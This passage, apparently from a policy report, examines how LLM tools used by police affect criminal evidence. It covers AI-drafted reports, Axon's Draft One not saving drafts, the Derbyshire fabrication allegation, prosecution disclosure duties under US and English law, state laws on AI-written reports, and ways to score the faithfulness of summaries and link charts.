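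In the Post Office scandal, courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices after the Horizon accounting system showed money missing from their branches. The system had faults, but the defendants couldn't prove it because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, had the technical records.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025) asked for views on changing the presumption. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely records. The presumption would then still apply to body-camera footage but not to an LLM's summary of it. That distinction is sensible, but transcripts are hard to classify because they look like recordings even though a speech-recognition model has predicted every word.

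The UK government also warned that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow cases down, especially fraud cases with thousands of digital documents. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, wanted prosecutors and software developers to bear the burden of proving that a system is reliable, and wanted prosecutors to accept that errors by probabilistic software can be important evidence for the defence.

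The consultation closed on 15 April 2025. The ministry doesn't appear to have published a response, and the government that held it left office in 2026. The presumption still seems to be the law.

It is hard to say what the presumption means for an LLM. A breath-test machine that reports the wrong alcohol level has malfunctioned, but when ADA added clear weather to a witness's account, it was working as designed, which was to produce probable text. A prosecutor could therefore prove that the software was running normally without proving that any sentence it wrote was right, and a court should treat these as separate questions.

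Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 may help the defence more. Under it, a machine-generated statement of fact that depends on information from a person is inadmissible as evidence of that fact unless someone proves that the information was accurate. If prosecutors offered an LLM's summary of a witness's account as proof of what happened, they would have to prove that the account was accurate, and they would normally need the witness to do so.

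### Section 78 and the missing expert

Under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court can exclude prosecution evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the police obtained the evidence. Section 78 doesn't set a minimum standard of accuracy, and a mistake in a statement wouldn't normally be enough to exclude it. The court would be more likely to admit the witness's evidence and let the defence ask about the mistake. The court is more likely to exclude the text if the defence has no fair way to test it, for example because the police have lost the recording.

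Calder and colleagues give the example of an officer who follows outdated advice from an AI policy assistant and breaches the codes of practice on police powers. The court wouldn't automatically exclude the evidence, though in a serious case it might stop the prosecution.

Exclusion is also less effective in a magistrates' court, where over 90% of criminal cases end. In the Crown Court, a judge can send the jury out while the lawyers argue about whether to admit evidence. Magistrates decide both admissibility and guilt, so they may already have read the evidence they must disregard.

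If the defence challenges a tool, somebody has to explain it. Calder and colleagues say it is unclear who that would be or how much they would have to disclose about how the tool works. An engineer from the supplier knows the product but has an interest in defending it. An academic is more independent but may never have used the version the police had, which the supplier may since have withdrawn. The force's own project manager can describe the settings and training but probably not why the model wrote a particular sentence.

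None of them could say from expertise alone whether that sentence is true. The most useful thing an expert could give the court is an error rate from tests on similar material. Knowing that a tool misstates one sentence in 100 would help a court decide how far to trust the summary, but the recording is a much better guide to whether the suspect said "no". When the recording exists, a dispute over the expert may waste everyone's time.

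### Most errors never meet these rules

Suppose that 1,000 magistrates' court cases each contain a serious error that reviewers missed. At the 73% guilty-plea rate that Calder and colleagues cite, at most 270 would go to trial. If the defence noticed the error in a third of those, the number of errors that anyone could challenge at trial would be

1,000 × (1 − 0.73) × 1/3 = 90, or 9%.

The same calculation for the Crown Court, where the guilty plea rate is 61%, gives 130, or 13%. The one-third is a guess, and some cases without a guilty plea collapse before trial, so the true numbers could be lower.

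The defence may check the case summary even when the defendant pleads guilty. It receives the summary before the first hearing, and defendants often know what happened better than anyone else in the case. A defendant can admit an assault but deny using a knife, for example. If the difference would affect the sentence, the judge can hear evidence about it in a *Newton* hearing.

But this check works badly for some errors. A defendant who was drunk may not remember what happened, and one who wasn't there when a witness spoke can't know what the witness said. English courts also give larger sentence discounts for earlier guilty pleas, which encourages defendants to decide before they have seen much of the evidence. A defence lawyer who believes a false detail in the summary may reasonably advise a client to plead guilty.

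Other cases end with even less scrutiny. For some minor offences in England and Wales, a single magistrate decides the case in private, using only the documents. If police arrest someone because of a false link and then release them without charge, no criminal court examines the link. Police may also close a case because a summary makes a true complaint look weak, and the victim is unlikely to learn that the tool left out the best evidence.

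### Who writes the suspicion?

Many criminal cases depend on the police report, so it matters who wrote it. Ferguson (2025) argues in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that AI drafting changes the basis of criminal cases. American law requires officers to have reasons for a stop, search or arrest, and writing the report makes them set those reasons out. If a model writes the first draft, it may supply reasons the officer never had, which Ferguson calls "generative suspicion".

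The order of events in a report can affect whether a search appears legal. An American police officer may pat someone down for weapons only if the officer already has reasonable suspicion that the person is armed. Suppose an officer pats a man down, finds a knife, and then says on camera, "Yeah, there was a bulge in his jacket." The officer may have seen the bulge before the search or felt it during the search. A model drafting the report would probably put the bulge first, because that is where reports normally put it. The draft would then appear to justify a search that may have been illegal.

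Mary Fan, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell, raises the objection that police reports were formulaic long before AI. Officers copied old reports and changed the names and dates. Ferguson accepts that many reports are mostly filled-in blanks, and describes a department that had trouble telling which reports came from Draft One because officers mixed its text with their usual material. Ferguson still thinks that writing and signing a report makes the officer responsible for what it says.

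The reply refutes any claim that AI is replacing careful, original prose. An officer who pastes "he made a furtive movement" into every report is already writing it regardless of what happened. But that officer knows where the phrase came from, and a defence lawyer can ask about it. With an AI draft, the officer may not know whether they saw the bulge first or only read that they did. Officers could avoid much of this problem by recording their reasons for a search before opening the draft.

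Ferguson also argues that paperwork discourages unnecessary arrests, so making it easier could lead to more of them. This is plausible, but the Manchester trial found that Draft One saved little or no time, so the argument would have to rest on reports feeling easier to write. Researchers could check whether arrests for minor offences rise after a department adopts the software.

### What prosecutors accept

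In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police chiefs that it would not accept report narratives written with the help of AI for now. It hoped that such reports would become reliable enough to use. The models have improved a great deal since then, so the reasons for the ban are weaker, but they still apply.

The prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, was less strict and warned officers in September 2026 to "be cautious", according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026). This warning lets departments keep experimenting, but by itself it doesn't specify what officers should check.

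A ban on AI-written reports is clearer, but prosecutors can enforce it only if they know which reports involved AI. It also treats a harmless grammar correction the same as an invented threat. It might be better to accept the reports and require someone to check the recording for each fact that the charge depends on. That could take a few minutes in a shoplifting case, and it would also catch mistakes in reports that officers wrote themselves.

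### The Derbyshire investigation

The report so far has covered honest mistakes, but police could also use AI to fabricate evidence deliberately. In June 2026, Derbyshire police said they were investigating one of their own officers over "the alleged use of AI systems" to create evidential material in a number of cases. The alleged offence is perverting the course of justice. At that point the force had removed the officer from frontline duties, and nobody had been arrested. *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (Beschizza, 2026) summarizes reports on the case by the BBC and the Guardian. The BBC described it as probably the first of its kind in Britain.

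These are allegations, and much is unclear from the early accounts. "Creating evidential material" could mean inventing a witness, which would be fabrication, or asking a chatbot to write up a real interview without permission, which might be closer to what ADA does with the force's approval. The case may be separate from the police watchdog's investigation of a senior Derbyshire officer over the alleged use of Copilot to make decisions.

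The Crown Prosecution Service said it was contacting defence teams and courts "in appropriate cases". This is necessary because a defendant who has already pleaded guilty may have no reason to suspect that a statement was false. Beschizza expects appeal courts to overturn convictions that rest on fabricated material, but someone must first identify those cases.

Rules on faked evidence might not help much either. The American committee has a draft rule on deepfakes that would also cover text. It would require the prosecution to show that an item is more likely than not authentic, but only after the defence had produced evidence that AI was used to fabricate it. The defence might hire a specialist to examine a fake video file, but a fake witness statement is ordinary police prose, and the best way to expose it is to find the witness and ask what they said.

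## What must be kept and disclosed

Disclosure is the prosecution's duty to give the defence material that may help its case. Using an LLM makes this duty harder to meet because it creates new material, such as drafts and logs, that may itself help the defence. Police and prosecutors can also use an LLM to search a large file for material they must disclose, but it may miss some.

### The records behind a summary

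An officer who uses a tool to summarise a case may see only the draft and the final text, but the software can keep many more records. In the fictional case of Craig Doyle, each record could help the defence in a different way.

| Record | What it could show the defence |
|---|---|
| Documents the tool retrieved | The search missed Reed's statement, so the model never had the line that helps Doyle |
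| The prompt, including the supplier's own instructions | The officer asked for "evidence that Doyle threatened Reed", not for an account of what happened |
| Each draft | The tool invented a package, or gave a different account each time |
| The officer's edits | The officer corrected some errors and missed others, or changed nothing |
| Model version and settings | The tool had a known fault that month |
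| Access log | The officer approved three pages after 20 seconds and never opened the statement |

The supplier's instructions are the hardest of these to get. In the ACLU paper *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, Stanley (2024) points out that a secret prompt could tell the model never to portray an officer as violating the Constitution. Stanley doesn't claim that any company does this, but if one did, the officer wouldn't know and couldn't tell the court.

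These records can also make honest police work look improper. Calder and colleagues warn that a long series of drafts could suggest police influenced a witness's account. But police who have kept the prompts and the recording can show where each change came from.

Keeping only the recording and running the tool again if anyone complains wouldn't be enough, because the new draft might not repeat the error.

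Storing drafts costs very little. A million drafts of 15 kilobytes each would take up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The main burden is staff time, since somebody has to list and review the drafts. Hertfordshire police found that disclosing every version added to the workload of disclosure officers and the CPS. Software that highlights the differences between the first draft and the signed version would save much of that time.

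### The American duties

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must give the defence favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment. *Giglio v. United States* (1972) applied this rule to evidence that damages a prosecution witness's credibility, which in that case was a promise not to prosecute the witness. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result.

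The Supreme Court held in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) that the duty to disclose covers evidence favourable to the defendant even if only the police know about it. A prosecutor therefore can't avoid the duty by not asking how an officer wrote a report, and good faith is no defence. However, before a defendant pleads guilty, prosecutors have no constitutional duty to hand over material that only damages a witness's credibility, and most defendants plead guilty.

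Under the Jencks Act, after a government witness testifies in a federal case, the defence can ask for the witness's earlier statements on the same subject. These include anything the witness wrote, signed or otherwise adopted, and any substantially word-for-word record made as the witness spoke. Many states have their own versions, often with earlier deadlines.

### The duty in England and Wales

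Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 and its code of practice, police must keep material that may be relevant to an investigation. A disclosure officer prepares a schedule that lists and briefly describes each item of unused material, which is relevant material that the prosecution doesn't rely on as evidence. The prosecutor must disclose anything that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution case or assisting the defence.

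This test is easier to meet than the *Brady* test because the material doesn't have to be important enough to change the result. But the Act's duty to disclose normally starts only when a defendant pleads not guilty in a magistrates' court or the court sends the case to the Crown Court. Prosecutors have a more limited duty before that. A defendant who pleads guilty at a first hearing in a magistrates' court therefore usually won't see the schedule.

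### A scar that nobody mentioned

Suppose Ellen Marsh sees a burglar leave her neighbour's house. Police record an interview with her, and a tool drafts her statement. The draft includes the sentence "He had a scar on his left cheek", though Marsh never mentioned a scar. The officer deletes the sentence and Marsh signs the corrected statement. Police later charge a man with no scar, and Marsh testifies against him.

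The recording shows that Marsh did not describe a different man and that the police did not remove evidence, although the draft on its own makes both seem likely. The defence still has good reasons to want the draft. If the tool invented a scar, it may have invented something else in the description that the officer missed. And if Marsh read the first draft, it could have affected her memory of the burglar's face.

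In an American federal court, the Jencks Act would cover the recording but probably not the draft, which Marsh neither wrote nor adopted. *Brady* and *Giglio* might apply to the draft, but if the recording is clear and the officer corrected the only error, a court would probably find that disclosing the draft wouldn't have changed the result. The draft would matter much more if police had lost the recording. Since a court would judge the draft's importance after the trial, a sensible prosecutor would hand it over anyway.

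English law is clearer. The code of practice requires police to keep draft witness statements that differ in content from the final version, a rule that long predates LLMs. Calder and colleagues conclude that the draft belongs on the schedule of unused material even if the officer corrected it before the witness signed. The prosecutor would probably have to disclose it, because the defence could use it to question Marsh's reliability.

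That could be unfair to Marsh, because a barrister might accuse her of changing a story she never told. The prosecutor can reduce the risk by sending the recording with the draft and a note that the tool invented the scar. Calder and colleagues found no consensus on which other records, such as prompts and metadata, police should keep or list.

American law is much more lenient with the police if nobody kept the draft. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), failing to preserve evidence that might have helped the defence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. A department could therefore lose a conviction because it saved a draft and forgot to disclose it, but it usually risks little if its software deletes every draft. This gives departments a perverse incentive to buy software that doesn't save drafts, which is a good argument for a law requiring them to keep drafts.

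### Draft One's disappearing drafts

EFF investigated Axon's Draft One in July 2025, using manuals and public records from police departments, and found that it saved neither the first draft nor later ones. An Axon product manager told a panel that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

Axon advertised an audit log, but the log recorded little more than that an officer had asked for a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings. It couldn't show whether the officer or the model had written "the subject made a threatening gesture".

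Some departments couldn't identify which reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida required a disclosure at the bottom of each one, so it was able to find more than 3,000 from a few months by searching for the words "draft one". Such a label could help a department find the affected cases if someone discovers a fault. Axon also tracked which reports used Draft One, and it exported the data for police in Frederick, Colorado, when the department struggled to answer a records request.

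Another Axon executive defended the deletion by comparing Draft One to a word processor. He or she argued that officers who type their reports aren't expected to save every version, so officers who use AI shouldn't have to either. EFF replied that a typed report is one person's work, while a Draft One report combines text from Axon's system with an officer's edits, so it should count as two records.

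The AI draft is the best evidence of whether the officer corrected anything, and Axon relies on that correction to make the product safe. Axon has a point about fairness, because keeping only AI drafts would record the ten machine errors a careful officer corrected but not the ten mistakes a careless officer typed and deleted. But an officer can explain in court why they typed a sentence and then deleted it, whereas nobody can testify about why the model wrote one. The AI draft is more like a report that a colleague wrote for the officer to sign, and any competent defence lawyer would want to see the colleague's version.

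These findings are more than a year old, and Axon may have changed the product since, at least for its Californian customers. When California passed its law on AI-written reports, EFF pointed out that departments there would have to stop using Draft One unless Axon changed it or officers saved the drafts themselves.

### What the states require

California's SB 524, codified as *Penal Code section 13663*, took effect in January 2026. Utah's SB 180, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took effect in May 2025. A Virginia bill, HB 1294, would go further than either law.

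| | California | Utah | Virginia bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Names each AI program used | States that the record contains AI content | As Utah, and marks the AI content where technically feasible |
| Certification | The officer has reviewed the report and its facts are true and correct | The author has read and reviewed the record for accuracy | As Utah |
| First draft | Kept as long as the final report | No rule | Kept as long as the final report |
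| Audit trail | Who used the AI, and which footage | No rule | As California, plus later changes |

California's law is stricter than Utah's but covers fewer tools. It applies to AI that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. An LLM that summarizes 200 witness statements or builds a link chart appears to fall outside it. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) describes a Code Four product that lets detectives ask questions about phone data, call logs and case files, and that can draft warrants. Police in California could have to keep the AI draft of a shoplifting report but not that of a warrant application to search someone's home. Utah's labelling rule covers any law enforcement record that generative AI helped to write, so it should cover a warrant application or a case summary.

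California's law also doesn't require police to keep any draft after the first. If an officer dislikes the first draft, generates two more and signs an edited version of the third, the department can comply by keeping the first, which may look nothing like the signed report. An earlier version of the bill would have required police to keep every draft. The final law doesn't mention prompts or model versions.

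Under the same law, a draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, which is fair because the officer didn't write it. A defence lawyer shouldn't be able to tell a jury that the officer "originally said" there was a knife when the knife appeared only in the software's draft. The lawyer could still try to use the draft to show that the tool added a nonexistent knife and that the officer failed to notice something else.

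Virginia's bill is the most relevant to intelligence work. The Virginia General Assembly text covers AI that generates investigative leads as well as AI that writes reports. According to PolicyRisk's *VA HB1294 2027*, the state's attorney general could sue a police department to enforce the rules. The bill seems to have been held over until 2027.

The Utah Legislature (2026) also considered strengthening the state's law with a bill that would have made police publish their AI policies and explain how they use certain settings. The bill passed the Senate 28–0 in February, but FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) shows no House vote on it before the Senate filed it away in March.

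Most other states seem to have no such law. CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026) reviewed four early adopters of AI legislation and found that Texas and Colorado had focused on other problems, such as discrimination by high-risk systems. SmarterArticles, citing Cowboy State Daily, reports that three Wyoming police departments were testing AI in August 2026 and that no law required them to keep a draft or disclose its use. Gay Woodhouse, a former state attorney general, said it would be "awful to lose a case because you used AI and didn't disclose it".

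Where there is no law, a prosecutor can set the rules, but can also withdraw them at any time. Grigg (2026) reports in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office in Arizona emailed police about disclosing AI use in their narratives.

### Using a model to find what helps the defence

An LLM could also help prosecutors meet their disclosure duties, because people often do this work badly. In 2017, the rape trial of Liam Allan, a student in London, collapsed after his lawyer received the messages from the complainant's phone. Police had held the messages for a long time, but the detective who looked through the download missed the ones that undermined the case.

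Police often cannot read everything. One officer spending ten seconds on each of 100,000 messages would need about 278 hours. English rules therefore let police search large amounts of digital material using keywords, samples and other tools, as long as they record what they did. Keywords work poorly on ordinary conversation. A search for "consent" or "lied" would miss "tbh nothing even happened that night", while a current LLM would probably identify it as relevant.

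Suppose 20 of the 100,000 messages would help the defence. A tool finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

0.9 × 20 = 18 useful messages, and 0.01 × 99,980 ≈ 1,000 irrelevant ones.

An officer can read these 1,018 messages in under three hours. If a keyword search would have found only half of the helpful ones, the tool finds eight more. But it also leaves two helpful messages among the 98,982 that nobody reads, and one of them might prove an alibi.

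Checking a random sample of the unread messages probably won't find it. The chance that a sample of 300 would include either of the two is roughly

300 × 2 ÷ 98,982 ≈ 0.6%.

An officer could check the sample, find nothing and honestly report that the search had worked. It would be more useful to search again with a different tool or a different question, or to let the defence suggest what to look for.

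The omission becomes a legal problem when it keeps the prosecution from disclosing something. American prosecutors who never saw the alibi message could still violate *Brady*, because the police had it and good faith is no excuse. There is a violation only if the message was important enough that disclosing it could have changed the result, which is often true of an alibi.

A tool that writes the descriptions on an English schedule could cause the same failure. Suppose it describes 400 pages of messages as "conversations between the complainant and a friend about college and travel". The description is accurate but omits the one line that places the suspect in another city. The prosecutor relies on it, doesn't ask for the messages and never discloses the line. A conviction might then fail on appeal, even though nobody meant to hide anything.

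Police should compare the tool with the realistic alternative, which may be a tired detective searching for six keywords, rather than with a perfect human reviewer. An LLM can also repeat its search as the case changes, an advantage that gets less attention. English prosecutors must keep reviewing disclosure as a case develops, especially after the defence sets out its case. If the defendant then says he was with his cousin Tariq, a detective is unlikely to reread 100,000 messages, but the tool can search them all again for Tariq overnight.

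The instruction matters because a tool asked for messages "relevant to the allegation" may leave out a friend's message mentioning Tariq's birthday party. Police could ask separately for material that supports the charge, contradicts it, damages a witness's credibility or suggests another suspect. They should then tell the defence what they asked. In larger English cases, the prosecution already uses a disclosure management document to explain how it searched digital material, and it could add the prompts and any known error rates to that document.

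UK policy broadly favours this kind of technology but is thin on detail. In a 2025 review for the government, the barrister Jonathan Fisher recommended that investigators make more use of technology, including AI, for disclosure. The National Police Chiefs' Council has had a covenant on using AI since 2023. Calder and colleagues call such guidance high-level and see a gap in its coverage of specific, practical risks to cases. It would help to have a national rule on how much disclosable material a tool may miss, with tools tested on old cases where lawyers already know what should have gone to the defence.

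### When the source is secret

Intelligence agencies and police sometimes hold material that could help a defendant but would expose an informant or a surveillance method. In England and Wales, this material is listed on a separate schedule for sensitive material. If it meets the disclosure test, the prosecutor needs a judge's permission to withhold it. If the trial can't be fair without it, the prosecution must disclose it or drop the case.

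In the United States, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge replace a classified document with an unclassified summary or an admission of the relevant facts. The defence may then see only the summary. If an LLM wrote it and turned "the source thought he might have seen Doyle" into "the source saw Doyle", the defence would have no way to find out. A person with the right clearance should compare every sentence of the summary with the original, and the judge should receive both.

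The tool's records can be sensitive too. A retrieval log might show that the tool opened a report from an informant inside Doyle's circle, and giving the defence that log could endanger the informant. Prosecutors could remove the entry, but they would first have to notice it among thousands of others.

Mixing sources makes disclosure harder. British law generally bars prosecutors from using intercepted calls as evidence, or even revealing in court that the interception happened. If an LLM condenses an intercepted call and three witness statements into one paragraph, someone has to identify which words came from the call before the paragraph can go to anyone outside the small group allowed to know about the interception. This would be fairly easy if the tool kept the source of every sentence. A safer approach is to keep restricted material out of the store the tool searches when it writes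 for the court, and to have a cleared lawyer check that material separately for anything that helps the defence.

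## How to measure whether a summary or link is supported

A court or police force can learn a tool's error rate only if someone compares its summaries with the source records, and the rate depends on what that person counts as an error.

### Counting claims and key facts

The marker first splits the summary into claims that could each be true or false by themselves. One sentence in the fictional summary about Craig Doyle was "On 5 March police saw him there with Liam Porter, handing over a package beside a grey Ford Focus." It makes at least six claims, and the reports support three: police saw two men at the garages, it was 5 March, and there was a grey Ford Focus. The reports don't support the claims that one man was definitely Doyle, that the other was Porter, or that anybody handed over a package.

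The sentence is wrong if marked as a whole, but half right if marked claim by claim. A police force comparing two tools therefore has to use the same written rules to split both sets of summaries into claims. Otherwise, the tool whose summaries are split into a larger number of trivial claims will look more accurate.

The marker then looks for the source passage behind each claim and gives the claim one of three marks:

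- Supported: a passage backs the claim, including who said it and how sure they were.
- Contradicted: a passage conflicts with the claim.
- Unsupported: no passage backs the claim or conflicts with it.

Strict rules help when checking details. The marking instructions in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025), for instance, require numbers and dates to match exactly. If two witnesses disagree about the colour of a van, "the van was blue" should count as supported only if the summary attributes it to the witness who said it.

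Claim precision is the share of claims that the sources support. If a summary makes 30 claims, of which 27 are supported, two are unsupported and one is contradicted, then

claim precision = supported claims ÷ all claims = 27 ÷ 30 = 90%.

To measure omissions, someone has to read the whole file and list the facts that had to appear, including any that help the suspect. They should do this before seeing the summary, because a fluent draft could anchor their view of what matters. If the list has 20 facts and the summary correctly states 16 of them, then

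key-fact recall = key facts present ÷ key facts listed = 16 ÷ 20 = 80%.

Neither precision nor recall is much use alone. A summary that says only "Police arrested a man on 3 March" could have a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%. A tool that copied out the entire file would score 100% on both, so the test also needs a length limit.

An expert who gives a single verdict on a whole summary can miss unfaithful sentences. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found that people who judge this way often accept a summary when most of its sentences are right. In one widely used collection, all five of the paper's LLM judges flagged at least one sentence in 14% of the summaries labelled faithful. When a person checked 27 of those sentences against the sources, 24 were unfaithful. Rating scales have a similar weakness. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) asked people to score summaries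 of court cases from 1 to 7, where a 6 meant that the summary covered nearly all the key facts, so a summary could score 6 even if it left out an alibi.

### Weighing errors by the harm they could do

Suppose the one contradicted claim is that Doyle threatened Adam Reed, when Reed said Doyle never did. That error could lead to an arrest, and the 27 correct claims wouldn't make up for it.

A severity weight can reflect a mistake's possible consequences. A police force might give 1 point to a mistake that is unlikely to affect any decision, 5 to one that could misdirect the investigation, and 25 to one that could affect an arrest, a charge or a plea. The next table applies these weights to two summaries with identical precision and recall.

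| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim precision | 90% | 90% |
| Key-fact recall | 80% | 80% |
| Points for three faulty claims | 25 + 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 |
| Points for four missing facts | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 |
| Total | 31 | 7 |

An error's weight should depend on the harm it could cause, not on whether the claim is contradicted or merely unsupported. ADA's fabricated detail about clear weather did not contradict anything the witness had said, but it was still a serious error.

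The weights are arbitrary, so officers and lawyers should agree on them before anyone sees the results. The force should also report the number of severe errors separately, because 25 trivial slips would score the same as one invented confession. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues ran a workshop with the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council in November 2025 and afterwards, in *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, recommended weighting errors by harm. One participant said that the errors left by a tool with 95% accuracy could be "the difference between a confession and something innocuous".

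### Scoring a link

A link on a chart contains several claims, and the marker should check each one. Reed told police on 9 March that Porter had threatened him on 1 March. Suppose a tool turns this statement into a link with two mistakes.

| Part of the link | What the file supports | What the tool reports | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line: who is connected | Porter and Reed | Porter and Reed | Right |
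| Type: how | A threat | A threat | Right |
| Direction: who did it to whom | Porter to Reed | Reed to Porter | Wrong |
| Date: when it happened | 1 March | 9 March | Wrong |
| Source: which record supports it | Reed's statement | Reed's statement | Right |

An average would give this link 60%, even though it presents the victim as the offender. Counting how many links still pass as the requirements get stricter is more informative. Suppose a tool reports 40 links in a file where the marker has listed 50 true ones.

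| The link has the right | Links | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 34 | 85% | 68% |
| Line and type | 30 | 75% | 60% |
| Line, type and direction | 28 | 70% | 56% |
| Line, type, direction and date | 24 | 60% | 48% |
| Line, type, direction, date and source | 22 | 55% | 44% |

A supplier could honestly advertise 85% precision for this tool, but a detective could use only 55% of its links without correcting them.

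Answers that are vague but not wrong can get partial credit. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026), a test of legal summaries, gives a single-value item 1 point if it matches the reference, half a point if one version contains the other, and 0 if they differ. A similar rule could give half a point to "financial ties" when the file shows that one man deposited another's cheques. It shouldn't apply to direction, such as who threatened whom, because those answers are either right or wrong.

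If a tool infers a link that no record states, the marker has no supporting passage to look for and has to judge whether the records make the inference reasonable. These links need a separate count. False merges do too, so that a developer can tell whether dozens of wrong links come from one bad merge or from many separate errors.

The smuggling studies didn't score their lines in any of these ways, so a force that did would have little published work to compare its results with.

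### There is no single correct summary

Two good officers can summarize the same file differently, and a detective taking over the case needs different facts than a prosecutor does when deciding on a charge. Ogbonna and colleagues found that this makes it hard to define a correct summary for a tool to match.

Some older automatic scores, such as ROUGE, compare the words in a summary with those in a reference summary. This works badly for evidence, because "Doyle threatened him" and "Doyle never threatened him" share most of their words.

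Comparing facts is better, but a reference summary can still make a tool look worse than it is. Dou and colleagues had 12 models summarize 100 US civil rights cases and compared the results with summaries by legal experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3% on a checklist of 26 items. A true fact that the expert had left out also lowered precision, so the score doesn't mean that a third of the model's facts were false. The researchers concluded that the models left things out more often than they made things up, and the real difference may be larger than the gap between these two scores.

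A force can avoid this problem by checking every claim against the source records and using the reference only to find omissions. It could sort facts into those that must appear, those that may, and those that must not, such as an officer's opinion in an MG5. Two markers could make separate lists, treat the facts they both chose as required, and discuss the rest. A standard checklist is a useful start but isn't enough. In the civil rights cases, 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts that weren't on the checklist, with an average of 6.8 per summary.

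The markers should include people who will use the summary and people with no stake in the tool. Ogbonna and colleagues suggest experienced officers, prosecutors, other lawyers and independent experts, partly because workshop participants worried that some officers might sabotage a test to protect their jobs. A defence lawyer would be especially good at noticing when a summary leaves out a fact that helps the suspect.

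Officers should summarize some of the same files without AI, and the markers should score those summaries without knowing who or what wrote them. A recall of 80% for the AI summaries would look poor if officers managed 95%, but rather good if they managed 65%.

### Three kinds of reference set

| Test files | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closed cases | They contain real slang, contradictions and messy records | Markers may know the verdict and choose facts that fit it |
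| Synthetic files with planted facts | The tester knows exactly which facts and links are there | Invented files are often tidier than real ones |
| Files that two experts have marked separately | Disagreements reveal doubtful judgments | They take a lot of time, and two experts may miss the same thing |

Ogbonna and colleagues prefer real police data where the law allows it, because tests on clean synthetic files can miss errors that appear with strong accents, shouting or ungrammatical speech. But the official summary of a closed case may be wrong, and using it as the answer key would then penalise a tool for correcting an officer's mistake.

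Expert marking takes a lot of time. Experts took one to four hours to write each summary of a civil rights case, and Dou and colleagues needed another 160 hours of human work to check their automatic scoring. A practical compromise is to plant facts in copies of closed files and have two experts mark a sample of the results.

The force also needs to know how often its markers agree. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, tested a tool that answers residents' questions about data centers. Researchers working in pairs marked 185 of its claims and agreed on 88.6% of them. Most of the claims were supported, so even two careless markers would often have agreed. The published percentages imply that both markers called a claim unsupported in only seven cases, while in 21 cases one did and the other didn't.

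Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Each marker called about 9.5% of claims unsupported. If the two had marked independently at that rate, they would have agreed on 0.905² + 0.095² ≈ 83% of claims. Kappa is therefore about

(0.886 − 0.828) ÷ (1 − 0.828) ≈ 0.34.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually call values between 0.2 and 0.4 "fair". Raw agreement can also make markers look worse than they are. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two people chose the better of two answers or called a tie. They agreed on only 66.5% of items, but kappa was 0.48 because chance agreement was much less likely.

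A low kappa often means that the rules are unclear, for example about whether "he seemed angry" supports "he was angry". It doesn't show which marker is wrong. The markers should clarify the rules and mark a fresh sample before anyone scores the tool.

### How automatic checkers work

Checking 30 claims against a long file can take a person hours, so testers often use software. Three methods are common.

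An entailment model is a fairly small program trained to score whether a claim follows from a source passage. A question-based checker generates questions from the summary, such as "Who threatened Reed?", and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the source. Questions drawn from the source can also reveal omissions, but only if one of them covers the missing fact. With an LLM judge, the tester gives a language model the claim, the source and a set of marking rules, and asks for a verdict.

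Entailment models take little compute and can work well when an answer stays close to the wording of its source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak found in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) that one such model caught 92.7% of the errors in such answers, compared with 91.5% for an LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On news summaries, which paraphrase more, it did barely better than chance. Police summaries also paraphrase constantly, as when "I was doing 40" becomes "the driver admitted speeding".

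The amount of text checked at once also affects how many unfaithful summaries a detector catches. Zhang and colleagues found that Vectara's detector missed most of them when it gave each summary a single score, but caught more when they checked each summary in segments.

An LLM judge needs to see the source. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges and measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing scores 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Showing them the source made much more difference than using a more expensive judge, even though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

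In one of their examples, a system answered that its documents didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The documents did give a price range, but a judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it. A police summary that wrongly stated that no witness described a weapon could pass the same check.

On news articles, giving the judge a good reference summary along with the source removed 82% of the precision gained from giving it the source alone. The judge may have treated differences from the reference as errors. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each error it reported cut false alarms by about 14%.

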